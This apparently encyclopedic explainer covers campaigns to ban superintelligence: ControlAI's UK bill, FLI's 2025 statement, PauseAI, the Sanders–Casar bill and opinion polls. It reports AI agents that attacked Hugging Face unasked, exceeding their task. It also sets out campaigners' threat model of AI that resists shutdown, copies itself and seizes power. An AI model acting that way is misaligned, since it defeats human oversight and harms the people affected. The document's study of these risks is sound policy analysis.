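# Campaigns to prohibit superintelligence outside the UK parliament

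## What is a superintelligence prohibition, and who campaigns for one?

A superintelligence prohibition is a legal ban on developing artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Some supporters want a permanent ban, while others want one that lasts until developers meet stated conditions. Nobody has built such a system, but several leading AI companies say they aim to. Since 2025, campaign groups have asked public figures and legislators in the United States, Canada, Germany and elsewhere to help outlaw it. These groups took their method from Britain, where a small non-profit began briefing members of parliament in late 2024. Bills for a ban reached the British Parliament and the US Congress about two weeks apart in September 2026.

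### What the terms mean

The definition above is close to the one in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter of October 2025 about AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Other texts define superintelligence by power instead of skill. ControlAI, the non-profit behind the British campaign, defines it as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft law for the UK, covers any AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, displace or circumvent the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would cover any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the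 destruction or disempowerment of humanity, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

If superintelligence is defined by skill, a superintelligence under human control is at least conceivable, and a ban could end once somebody showed how to build one. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, an opinion piece of September 2026, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, instead describes swarms of autonomous systems "which no human can control". This makes uncontrollability part of the definition, so a safe superintelligence becomes a contradiction in terms and a permanent ban follows almost by definition. An engineer who expects to solve the control problem would reply that his system is not a superintelligence in this sense.

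Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system. Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI leads to the death of all or nearly all humans. Campaigners usually present extinction as the worst result of losing control, but a person can fear loss of control without expecting extinction. The 2025 open letter is compatible with that view, since it lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to national security and extinction.

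Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced the British bill, argued in PoliticsHome in July 2026 that nobody would control a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods, because it would resist shutdown, improve itself and copy itself. The reasoning is roughly that developers train current systems on data instead of writing their behaviour line by line, so they cannot inspect the code to learn what a system will aim at. Whatever its aim, the system will do better if it stays switched on and gains resources. A system that beats people at planning, persuasion and hacking would also be able to stop them from switching it off. One peer told the House of Lords on 8 January 2026 that such systems "simply would not allow us to pull the plug out" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Sobel concludes that a superintelligence would be a threat actor in its own right, as dangerous to the country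 that built it as to everybody else, so no country gains by building one first.

It is hard to dispute that no one has a method for controlling a superintelligence today. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a Labour politician quoted a blog post in which OpenAI conceded this. OpenAI wrote that nobody should deploy such systems without being able to control them, and that this "requires more technical work". The claim that nobody will find a method in time is a forecast, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejects it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that AI can be built safely and that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build it. The incident both sides cite most took place in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site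 for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. It is consistent with either view. The agents ignored the limits of their task, as campaigners predict stronger systems will, but they hurt no one and did little economic damage.

### Prohibition, pause and pacing

News reports often run together three demands that differ in what they would stop and for how long.

A prohibition targets only superintelligence. The signatories of the 2025 letter want it outlawed until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The Associated Press reported this as a call for a "ban" in a story that The Independent ran as *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. The story included an objection from one signatory, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that the proposal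 was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. He is right about the proposal's form, but a requirement that nobody can currently meet works as a ban until somebody meets it. Miotti wants a worldwide prohibition and names no conditions for lifting it.

Anyone who wants to outlaw a thing that does not exist has to decide what an inspector would look for. ControlAI's draft for the UK answers with "precursors", of which it has several sorts:

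- resources, above all the computing power for AI work;
- skills, namely cyberattack, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology such as weapons, wherever a system can do these without meaningful human direction;
- "accelerants", chiefly the automation of AI research itself.

A person would commit an offence by working towards superintelligence on purpose or with reckless disregard of the risk, and a material improvement in one of the four skills would create a presumption that the risk was substantial. Individuals would face up to life in prison, and companies would face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Miotti says that other AI development would continue, but this is doubtful for general-purpose models, because a model that gets better at programming probably also gets better at breaking into computers. The draft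 has a clause on such "transferable gains". As an enforceable law, the prohibition would therefore cover some systems that are nowhere near superintelligence.

A pause temporarily stops the training or release of advanced AI, whether or not the systems come close to superintelligence. In July 2026 about 400 people marched in San Francisco with Stop the AI Race. The group's single demand, according to the Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026), was that the head of every major AI company commit to pausing if all the others credibly did the same. By November the group was asking instead for a treaty between the United States and China to ban superintelligence, as enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»* reported from Agence France-Presse. Campaigners move easily between the two demands, and the Sanders–Casar bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on the most advanced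 systems below it.

Pacing means coordinating to slow the most advanced AI development without banning superintelligence. The word entered the debate in September 2026 with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreements with authoritarian states. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*), and Miotti counts Elon Musk, the head of xAI, among those who made the same call.

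The campaigners thought that the people proposing to slow down had at last admitted the danger but chosen the wrong response. Miotti wrote that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat", since it would still lead to superintelligence. In Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*, Sanders made the same point with the example of a car heading for a cliff, whose driver should brake rather than just ease off the gas. Their objection holds only if extra time cannot make superintelligence safe. Amodei argues that it can, because current models are good enough to learn from, and a year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger. In his November essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he feared that authoritarian states would build it first. But he and ControlAI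 both want to restrict the use of AI to develop AI. His outline for legislation includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and ControlAI's draft would make automating AI research a crime.

### The groups and their forerunners

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit that works largely through open letters that any member of the public may sign. It asks for the conditional prohibition set out in the 2025 letter, but its earlier and better-known demand was for a pause. Its *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and the laboratories were to use it to write shared safety protocols under independent audit. If they did not act quickly, governments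 should impose a moratorium. The letter gathered more than 31,000 signatures. Amodei wrote in 2026 that the idea "made little sense back then", because the models of 2023 could not yet act, deceive or hack well enough for anyone to learn much from studying them.

Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, a separate non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike the letter, it proposes no policy, so people who disagree about policy could sign it. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did, as did Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives. Campaigners have relied on the statement ever since, and the British campaign statement opens with a paraphrase of it. They can cite it as evidence that the company heads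 consider the danger real, but not as evidence of support for a ban, and Amodei's essays show how far acknowledging the danger can be from supporting one.

ControlAI concentrates on legislators. Its staff brief them or their aides on the extinction risk and ask them to take a public position. It wants governments to prohibit superintelligence at home and then build an international agreement, with inspections and sanctions modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. In March, ControlAI (2026) reported a team of fewer than 15 people, with one staff member each in Canada and Germany, and announced plans to expand to the rest of the G7. Its backers include Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*.

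Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, a volunteer movement, in Utrecht in May 2023, and its first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to its own history. In October 2024, PauseAI (2024) proposed a treaty among all UN member states and an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency that would approve large training runs. Without a guarantee of safety, nobody could train a general system that had more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), used more than 10^25 computing operations in training, or was expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. Narrow systems, such as those that help diagnose cancer, would be exempt. PauseAI adds that if aligning AI with human aims proves impossible, no one should ever train such systems, which would turn its pause into a prohibition. The movement is distinct from Stop AI, a group known for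 direct action against OpenAI. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reported that both groups condemned the attempted firebombing of Altman's house in April 2026 and denied that the suspect had ever been a member, though he had been active on PauseAI's chat server.

### The British model

ControlAI began briefing UK lawmakers about extinction risk in November 2024 and is now repeating the campaign elsewhere. It says it has briefed more than 150 parliamentarians and the prime minister's office, and that about half of those it briefs go on to support the campaign. More than 100 had done so by December 2025. They signed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which is milder than the organisation's own position. It says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and that the government should keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI, but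 it does not use the word "ban". The published list has 120 different names, made up of 44 MPs, 44 members of the House of Lords and 32 members of the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, so the figure to compare with other national parliaments is 88. The demand for a ban came later. On 8 September 2026, Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted, using a procedure that lets a backbench MP make a short case for a new law. The government said that it was not the right approach.

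### How far a lawmaker can go

A sitting lawmaker can commit to a prohibition in several ways, and campaigners' totals sometimes mix them.

| Step | What the lawmaker does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Remark | Raises the risk in a debate, a hearing or an interview | Some speaking time; the lawmaker picks the words and can qualify them later |
| Letter to the executive | Signs a joint request to a minister or head of government | A public demand on the government, which is awkward for members of the governing party |
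| Campaign statement | Lets a campaign group publish their name under its text | An email, then a lasting association with the group and with wording that somebody else wrote |
| Cosponsorship | Formally adds their name to a colleague's bill | Responsibility for every clause, including the penalties |
| Vote | Votes for or against a text that may become law | A recorded yes or no, perhaps against the party's line |

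On 29 January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a Lords debate on an international moratorium and thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham in a letter to back Sobel's bill and to pursue a global agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20, according to *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026). The signatories included Labour members such as John McDonnell, who were asking their own leader to reverse his government's position.

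To judge what a signature is worth, one has to read the text as well as know the order of the steps. In Britain the letter asked for a ban and the campaign statement only for regulation, so signing the letter is the stronger commitment, whatever the form. The statement had 88 Westminster names and the letter more than 70, a surprisingly small drop. Timing may partly explain this, since the letter went out three days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, and weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The two groups are also not identical. For example, the broadcaster Floella Benjamin signed the letter but is not on the published list of the statement's supporters.

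Sponsoring a bill takes more commitment, though less than it would if the bill were likely to pass. Private members' bills in Britain seldom become law and serve mostly to raise awareness and put pressure on ministers, according to the lawyers' commentary in Mondaq, *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. The commentary judged Sobel's bill, due for second reading on 13 November 2026, unlikely to progress much further. The Los Angeles Times considered the American bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

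## Who signed the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, and how was it received?

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a 30-word statement and invited the public to sign it. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, as well as "strong public buy-in". A short preamble lists the dangers and gives the statement's purpose, "to create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures "oppose a rush to superintelligence". The statement does not set out a detailed policy.

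The statement was launched in October 2025, although FLI's website gives other dates. Bloomberg's report, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), was published at 4:01 a.m. Universal Time on 22 October. FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), is dated 27 March 2026 but describes a launch "today", and FLI's index of open letters gives 22 September 2025. The press release also still has the launch-day figure of five Nobel laureates, although FLI was counting eight by the start of November.

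### Two conditions and no judge

FLI did not say which scientists count towards a "broad consensus", how they would express it, or how much dissent it would allow. Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for the companies that want to build superintelligence, so including or excluding them could change whether a consensus exists. Before anyone has built a superintelligence, scientists would also have to agree in predicting that developers will build it safely, which would require trusting both the method and the people applying it.

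Some signatories sent notes with their names, several of which Hardin reproduces, and these show how differently they understood the standard. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, one of the founders of modern AI, wants scientists first to work out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people, whether through misalignment or malicious use". Misalignment means that a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Bengio's condition is stricter than the statement, because a criminal could still do great harm with a perfectly controlled system. Jon Wolfsthal, a former official of the US National Security Council, would hold the technology back until "developers and their funders" know that it cannot escape human control, which leaves the judgement to the people with the most to gain. Another signatory, in the blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence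 For Now* (2025), wanted the risk of everyone dying to be very low, though not zero.

The actor Stephen Fry, who signed the statement, wrote that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If he is right, scientists can never reach the consensus required to lift the prohibition, so it would be permanent, much like the ban that Miotti of ControlAI wants.

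The second condition, public buy-in, is vaguer still, since FLI did not say whose consent counts or how to measure it. FLI's evidence that buy-in is lacking was a survey of 2,000 adults in the United States. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* agreed that neither condition held, but cited a Pew survey about the growing use of AI in daily life rather than about superintelligence. A superintelligence would affect people in other countries just as much, and an American poll cannot establish their consent. Democracies usually record consent by a vote in the legislature. If that is how consent is measured, the second condition would return the decision to the lawmakers whom other campaigners are trying to recruit.

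News outlets described the statement's demand in different terms. Bloomberg called it a ban, SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) a suspension, and Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) a pause. The Center for AI Safety called it a moratorium in its newsletter. Stuart Russell claimed that the statement was only a demand for safety measures, but its organisers described it as a call for a ban. FLI headed its next newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, and *Sign the Statement on Superintelligence*, the campaign's kit of posts for supporters to share, included the phrase "calling to ban the reckless development of superintelligence".

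Russell's description fits the first condition fairly well. Regulators keep a new medicine off the market until its maker shows that it is safe, and nobody calls that a ban on medicines. But a drug company has trials to run and a regulator to apply to, and a company hoping to build superintelligence would have neither. The second condition is not a safety measure, because the public could refuse a system that every scientist considered safe. "Moratorium" is also slightly inaccurate, since moratoriums usually have a fixed term, like the six months in FLI's 2023 letter. The statement is a prohibition with conditions for lifting it, and CBS News came close to that description with "ban, for now" in the headline of *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban*.

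### The signatories

The scientists who signed gave the statement its authority. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Hinton also shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Hinton and Bengio developed some of the techniques that today's language models depend on. Russell also signed, as did three other Nobel laureates: the physicists Frank Wilczek and John Mather and the economist Daron Acemoğlu.

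Yao and another signatory, Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Their signatures are useful to campaigners because a common objection to any proposed ban is that China would carry on regardless. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* pointed out that they had signed while competition between the United States and China was intensifying. As professors, though, they cannot commit their government to anything. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), they later joined Bengio and Russell in signing another declaration at a meeting on preventing large-scale harm from AI-enabled attacks.

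The signatories included Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. Paolo Benanti, the friar who advises the Pope on AI, also signed, as did two American evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. Moore called smarter-than-human machines immoral and unnecessary. Kim was milder, warning against racing ahead "without clear and morally informed parameters".

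The most surprising signatories were Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and the radio host Glenn Beck, both from the American right. They signed the same text as Rice and Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland. CBS News, drawing heavily on the Associated Press, interpreted their support as an attempt by FLI to reach Trump's political base while his staff were working to reduce limits on AI.

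Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan, were the best-known signatories. Others included the artists will.i.am, Kate Bush and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and the businessmen Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple, and Richard Branson of Virgin. In a note, Gordon-Levitt complained of chatbots that imitate people, "groom our kids" and earn fortunes from advertising, which he thought was what technology companies really meant by "superintelligence". Bengio's concern was very different. People can mean quite different things by a sentence this short, so a signature is weak evidence that the signer would support any particular law.

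Some signatories worked for companies that a prohibition would restrict. SiliconANGLE counted two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic on launch day, and the newsletter The Rundown AI identified one as Leo Gao of OpenAI in *Open letter demands halt to superintelligence development*. By November, FLI also listed researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta, and executives of smaller AI companies, including Emad Mostaque.

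The heads of the leading companies did not sign, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. Nor did Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, or David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI. Gizmodo reported that FLI still put their past remarks on the statement's website. Altman had written in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Max Tegmark, the physicist who presides over FLI, told CBS News that he had written to the chief executives of all the major American developers without expecting them to agree. He said he sympathized with them because they were stuck in a race and felt "an irresistible pressure to keep going".

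Maggie Harrison Dupré of Futurism, in *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon*, found Altman's silence striking because he had signed earlier warnings. He was probably silent because the one-sentence warning of 2023 did not restrict his company, while this statement called for a ban on something he was telling audiences he might achieve within five years. Musk had signed FLI's pause letter in 2023 while quietly founding an AI company. Suleyman sought a middle position. Within weeks he had criticised people who want superintelligence to replace humans and announced that he would build a "humanist superintelligence", as PauseAI noted with some irritation in *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*.

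### Did any sitting lawmaker sign?

A few legislators in Europe signed the statement. SiliconANGLE counted three members of the European Parliament at launch, and CBS News mentioned "several British and European parliamentarians". Neither outlet named them, and the British ones could be MPs or members of the House of Lords.

In September, Euronews (2025) listed Brando Benifei, an Italian socialist who co-chairs the European Parliament's working group on AI, and Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, among the signatories of a different text. This was a call, launched at the United Nations, for governments to agree by 2026 on "red lines", meaning uses of AI too dangerous to permit. Both are obvious candidates to have signed the superintelligence statement too, and Robinson signed both texts, but signing the call does not establish that they signed the statement.

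In the United States, FLI counted seven former members of Congress, from both parties, and no current ones. FLI was publicising every prominent supporter it had, so it would hardly have left out a sitting senator. The pattern looks similar in Canada. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* reported dozens of Canadian signatories, including former heritage minister Pascale St-Onge, but mentioned no serving member of parliament.

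By December 2025, FLI's statement had more than 120,000 signatures, but perhaps only a handful were from sitting lawmakers, while more than 100 British parliamentarians had supported ControlAI's statement. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FLI, because ControlAI's text was milder and FLI mainly sought scientists and celebrities. Still, much of the difference is probably because ControlAI's staff met legislators one at a time, whereas FLI published a letter for anyone to sign.

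### Reception

Most news outlets led with the signatories. Prince Harry or Meghan appeared in headlines from Bloomberg, Gizmodo and The Independent, which ran *Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and Will.i.am join unlikely alliance*. Tegmark was pleased, since earlier arguments about AI had been "the nerds versus the nerds" and he thought the criticism had now "gone very mainstream".

Several American reporters doubted that anything would follow from the statement. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) recalled that Silicon Valley had not heeded FLI's 2023 pause letter, and Greg Otto of CyberScoop left open whether governments would step in or companies would regulate themselves. CBS News reported that companies sometimes exaggerate what their products can do, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell how near the danger is. Tegmark acknowledged the hype but said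 AI had still advanced faster over four years than most people had predicted.

The statement exposed a split on the American right. Semafor reported growing unease about AI among some of Trump's most ardent supporters, while Trump himself was embracing the technology. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* contrasted Moore, an early supporter and adviser of Trump, with the White House. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science policy director, had recently dismissed talk of existential risk, and the week before, Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" after one of its executives warned about the risks of AI. Transformer disclosed that FLI gives money to its publisher, so its view that the coalition is growing deserves some skepticism. A report from Turning Point USA, the conservative youth organisation, may be better evidence. It described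 the statement and its warnings neutrally and did not suggest that banning a technology might conflict with conservative principles.

Support on the left came partly through Ekō, a group that campaigns against corporate abuses and ran its own petition for the same text. Progressives have often complained that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. Harrison Dupré made a similar complaint, writing that chatbots and image generators were already spreading misinformation, producing illegal pornography and pushing some users into mental health crises, and that AI could do damage without reaching superintelligence. PauseAI, which is further from party politics, was delighted. It found the demand very close to its own, and many of its members signed.

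Agence France-Presse reported from Paris that the signatories wanted an "end" to the development of AI that can outsmart humans, in a story that SpaceDaily ran as *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The story connected the statement with the previous month's red-lines call, which makes the letter look like one appeal in a series. BetaKit, which covers Canadian technology, also noted the repetition, writing that Hinton and Bengio had signed "yet another open letter".

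Asian readers mostly got the story from Western news agencies. The Jakarta Post's *AI experts, politicians urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) carried the French agency's report. South Korea's Asia Business Daily mentioned AI scholars alongside "far-right figures" in its headline, relayed Reuters' view that conservatives were becoming anxious about AI, and gave more attention than other outlets to the Chinese scientists. It also repeated Tegmark's remark to the Financial Times that more and more people see the greatest threat in the machines themselves rather than in rival companies or countries.

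### How many signatures?

The reports also gave very different totals because the count was rising quickly. The Daily Beast reported more than 2,000 signatories, while Agence France-Presse reported 700. FLI had collected several hundred names before the launch and then opened the statement to the public. Its later totals come from the newsletter already mentioned and its successor, *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025). FLI's archive dates the two issues to 1 November and 1 December respectively.

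| When | Signatures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Launch and first days | more than 700 | SpaceDaily |
| | more than 800 | Nation Thailand, Asia Business Daily |
| | more than 1,300 | Gizmodo |
| | more than 1,500 | BetaKit |
| | more than 2,000 | The Daily Beast |
| 22 October, 6:10 p.m. | more than 15,000 | FLI |
| Late October | more than 29,000 | Turning Point USA |
| | more than 50,000 | Center for AI Safety |
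| 1 November | almost 65,000 | FLI |
| November | 108,738 | PauseAI |
| 1 December | more than 120,000 | FLI |
| 12 February 2026 | 134,015 | FLI |

Almost half of the signatures arrived in the first ten days. The final total is about four times that of the 2023 pause letter. FLI still showed 134,015 on 17 June 2026, four months after the last row of the table, so it has probably stopped updating the figure and the true number may be a little higher.

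A copy of the statement's website saved on 26 July 2026 has a lower number, 71,390. That would fit the first days of November 2025, between FLI's 65,000 and PauseAI's 108,738. Most likely, the page contains an old number that a script updates when a visitor opens it, and the saved copy kept the old one. FLI could instead have deleted duplicates and false names, but that would have meant removing nearly half the list.

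The Future of Life Institute (FLI) notes beneath the lower number that this count includes 5,000 signatures from Ekō's petition. FLI says it checks every signature it publishes by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review each one. It may also contact prominent signatories directly or look for a public declaration. It does not say whether the Ekō signatures go through the same process, but they are a small share of the total, and the argument about lawmakers does not depend on them.

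### The complaint that it had no details

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump White House earlier in 2025, and others criticised the statement on X. According to the Center for AI Safety's summary, they objected that the text did not specify how to implement a moratorium and that implementing one would be difficult. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, and others replied that a statement of consensus is useful because it motivates people to work out the specifics.

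The history of these letters supports Alexander on the first point. FLI's 2023 letter was full of specifics, and none of the major companies obeyed it. Within eleven months of the 2025 statement, campaigners and legislators had drafted laws in Britain and the United States. Alexander cannot give the statement much credit for these drafts, since ControlAI had begun briefing British lawmakers a year before it appeared. But a petition does not need to contain a bill, and the preamble's only stated aim was to create common knowledge.

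Ball's second point has held up better. Under a ban on "development", engineers need to know which training runs are illegal, but developers often cannot predict what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. ControlAI's draft law avoids this problem by using a list of precursors, so it also covers systems far below superintelligence. Someone who signed FLI's statement to stop a distant and frightening machine might well refuse to support that law.

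Some of the open questions are about the aim itself, although Alexander's reply assumes that people who agree on the aim will later agree on the means. Fry's note implies that the ban should never end, Bengio's describes how to advance "safely toward superintelligence", and Wolfsthal would rely on the developers' own knowledge. Legislators would have to choose between these positions, and any choice would lose the support of some of the coalition. Campaigners can fairly cite the statement as evidence that a wide range of prominent people oppose the present race, but not as support for a particular bill.

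Harrison Dupré separately questioned the signatories' assumption that superintelligence is achievable, which some experts doubt. This matters less than it seems, because if nobody can build superintelligence, forbidding it does no harm, and only the rules about precursors have drawbacks.

### What FLI did next

*Control Inversion*, a November 2025 study by FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, argues that the first country or company to build superintelligence would not gain the power it hoped for, because the system would take power from its creators. If so, racing makes no sense even for a government that cares only about its own advantage, and Ball's worry about enforcement is less serious, since rivals would have their own reasons to hold back. But rivals would first have to believe the argument, which rests on Aguirre's judgement that people would lose control of a superintelligence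 built by current methods.

FLI's political work in the following months mostly concerned other issues. It opposed a plan to override American states' AI laws, and in February 2026 it began Protect What's Human, a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI safety rules. It had also advertised for a policy advocate in Britain and for representatives in South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

The call for a prohibition returned on 4 March 2026 in the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a set of principles that FLI announced with conservative, progressive and civil society groups. The coalition had met privately in New Orleans in January, according to Intelligibberish's *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* (2026), and more than 40 organisations and 90 individuals signed the declaration. Bannon, Rice and Branson, who had signed the October statement, also signed this one. Intelligibberish reported that the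 signatories wanted an outright prohibition of superintelligence and criminal accountability for AI companies. However, it is a small outlet that tends to dramatise, and FLI's short summary of the declaration does not mention superintelligence. The summary discusses companies that replace people in more and more roles and concentrate power in unaccountable institutions.

That wider agenda partly answers the complaint about present harms, but it makes the ban one demand among several. It also attracted signatories unlike the celebrities who signed the October statement. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions, signed the declaration, as did SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Unlike celebrities such as Prince Harry, unions have members in every congressional district and lobbyists in Washington.

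## Does the public support a prohibition?

Most Americans tell pollsters that companies should not build superintelligence under present conditions, but far fewer choose a ban when strict regulation is the alternative. Whether FLI's condition of public buy-in is met therefore depends partly on which question pollsters ask.

### The poll behind the statement

The polling firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 American adults online for FLI's survey between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", defined as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The firm told them that Meta and OpenAI intended to build it, that it might follow human-level AI within months or even weeks, and that proponents expected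 enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks.

Transformer reported that 30% of respondents said nobody should ever build such systems, and another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people could control them and make them safe. Bryson Gillette classed these two groups, 64% in total, as "not bought in". It classed 16% as ambiguous and 16% as bought in, meaning that they would let development go ahead through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Only 5% chose "as quickly as possible", which leaves about 11% for normal business processes.

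FLI's press release simplified these answers. Hardin wrote that 64% thought superintelligence should wait for "scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable". That wording is closer to FLI's own statement than to the answer people chose, and it does not mention the 30% who would not accept superintelligence even then. FLI's fuller summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), does mention them. The press release's 73% for "robust regulation" comes from a different question, about whether development should be slow and heavily regulated; 12% were opposed. In answer to another question, 64% favoured an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe.

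Tegmark said in the press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible" from 100. The remainder includes people who gave ambiguous answers or had no opinion, and the 11% who would leave development to normal business. Companies normally compete, so Tegmark counted that 11% as rejecting a race they had more or less accepted. The survey supports the claim that 64% object to building superintelligence under current conditions and 16% do not.

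Even the 5% depends on the format of the question. When respondents rated several approaches to advanced AI separately, 39% of those who scored lowest on a test of AI knowledge supported "unrestricted development". Low scorers were 15% of the sample, so these supporters alone make up about 6% of adults.

### Other polls

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that polls on AI risk, had asked a similar question with YouGov before FLI ran what it believed was the first large public survey on the subject. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reported that 63% of respondents agreed that regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence, 16% disagreed and 21% did not know. The survey probably dates from September 2023, since Mind Matters' *New Poll Says Most People Don’t Want “Super AI”* (2023) described a recent poll with a similar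 result that October. The result is close to FLI's two years later, although the questions differed.

The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on the subject again in June 2026. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), and the survey's full wording, in *AI Toplines* (2026), make this the most useful source on how much the alternatives matter.

Several polls came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar bill. According to Common Dreams, it released the results on 9 September, the day after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that Bryson Gillette polled 1,000 registered voters at the end of September. The poll defined superintelligence as AI smarter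 than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion, and 61% of respondents expected people to keep little or no control over such a system.

For Canada and continental Europe, the best evidence is a survey that Public First, a London research firm, ran for Politico from 13 to 15 September. Respondents in six countries chose between pausing AI to reduce its risks and continuing for its benefits, according to Digi24's Romanian report *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. Irtafax's Ukrainian report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) gives the sample as more than 2,000 people in each country. The survey did not include Australia. The question was about AI development in general, so the answers don't measure support for a superintelligence ban in Canada or Germany.

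Other pollsters, including Blue Rose Research (2026), asked only about the speed of AI development. The Economist and YouGov did too, and their results appeared in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported an autumn poll on speed by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre.

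| Date | Respondents | Question, in brief | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
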